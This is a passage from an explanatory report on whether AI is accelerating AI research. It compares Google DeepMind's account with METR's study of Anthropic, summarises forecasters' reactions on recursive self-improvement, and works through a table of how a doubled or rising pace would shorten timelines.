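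### Google DeepMind's different account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company credited that result to more compute and organisational investment.

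A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements can be true. As improvements get harder to find, a company needs more research labour each year just to keep its pace. AI could provide that extra labour and so become essential to progress without speeding it up. The interview may also refer to models that came after the October figures, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely for any help from AI.

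Anthropic and DeepMind may also differ because Anthropic had improved slowly by METR's measure before October 2025, so it had more room to speed up. Each company uses its own index with a different mix of tests, and the two indexes may respond differently to the same improvement. Anthropic may also get more out of AI in research. No outside organisation has published a comparable study of DeepMind, so it isn't possible to tell how much each explanation contributes.

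If DeepMind's account of Gemini 4 Argon is right, compute still matters a great deal at one leading developer, so METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't necessarily apply to the whole industry.

### How forecasters responded

METR's study changed some forecasts considerably. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

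Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford stressed that the acceleration is visible only when the data include unreleased models, and that the scores of public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation could be close by the end of that year.

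Mowshowitz's view changed little, because he already expected rapid acceleration. He pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Dwarkesh Patel also expected AI to match the best human AI researchers soon. Sceptics had reasons to keep their view too, since a temporary doubling of pace doesn't refute Ramez Naam's argument that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

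Most of these forecasters reacted to the same study, and few had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, so their agreement adds little to METR's judgement. The surprise at METR's result is more informative, because it shows that well-informed outsiders had misjudged progress inside a leading company by a wide margin.

### What a doubled pace implies

If AI progress doubled in speed, six years of progress would take three. This would strain institutions, since a government that takes two years to pass a law would have to plan for what used to be four years of change. But it wouldn't yet be a takeoff lasting months, and progress could slow again if AI's help with research stopped growing while improvements kept getting harder to find.

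A fast takeoff depends on whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising. Suppose each block of progress that used to take two years changes the pace in one of three ways.

| Block of progress | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace rises by 1 each block | Pace doubles each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Third | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
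| Fourth | 12 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 48 months | about 31 months | 22.5 months |

In theory, only the last path would become vertical. This would happen after two years, as in Solomonoff's example, but training runs, physical experiments and the supply of chips would slow it before then.

The three paths are identical for the first 12 months. Anthropic's acceleration had lasted about a year when METR finished its study, so we can't yet tell from the scores which path the company is on.
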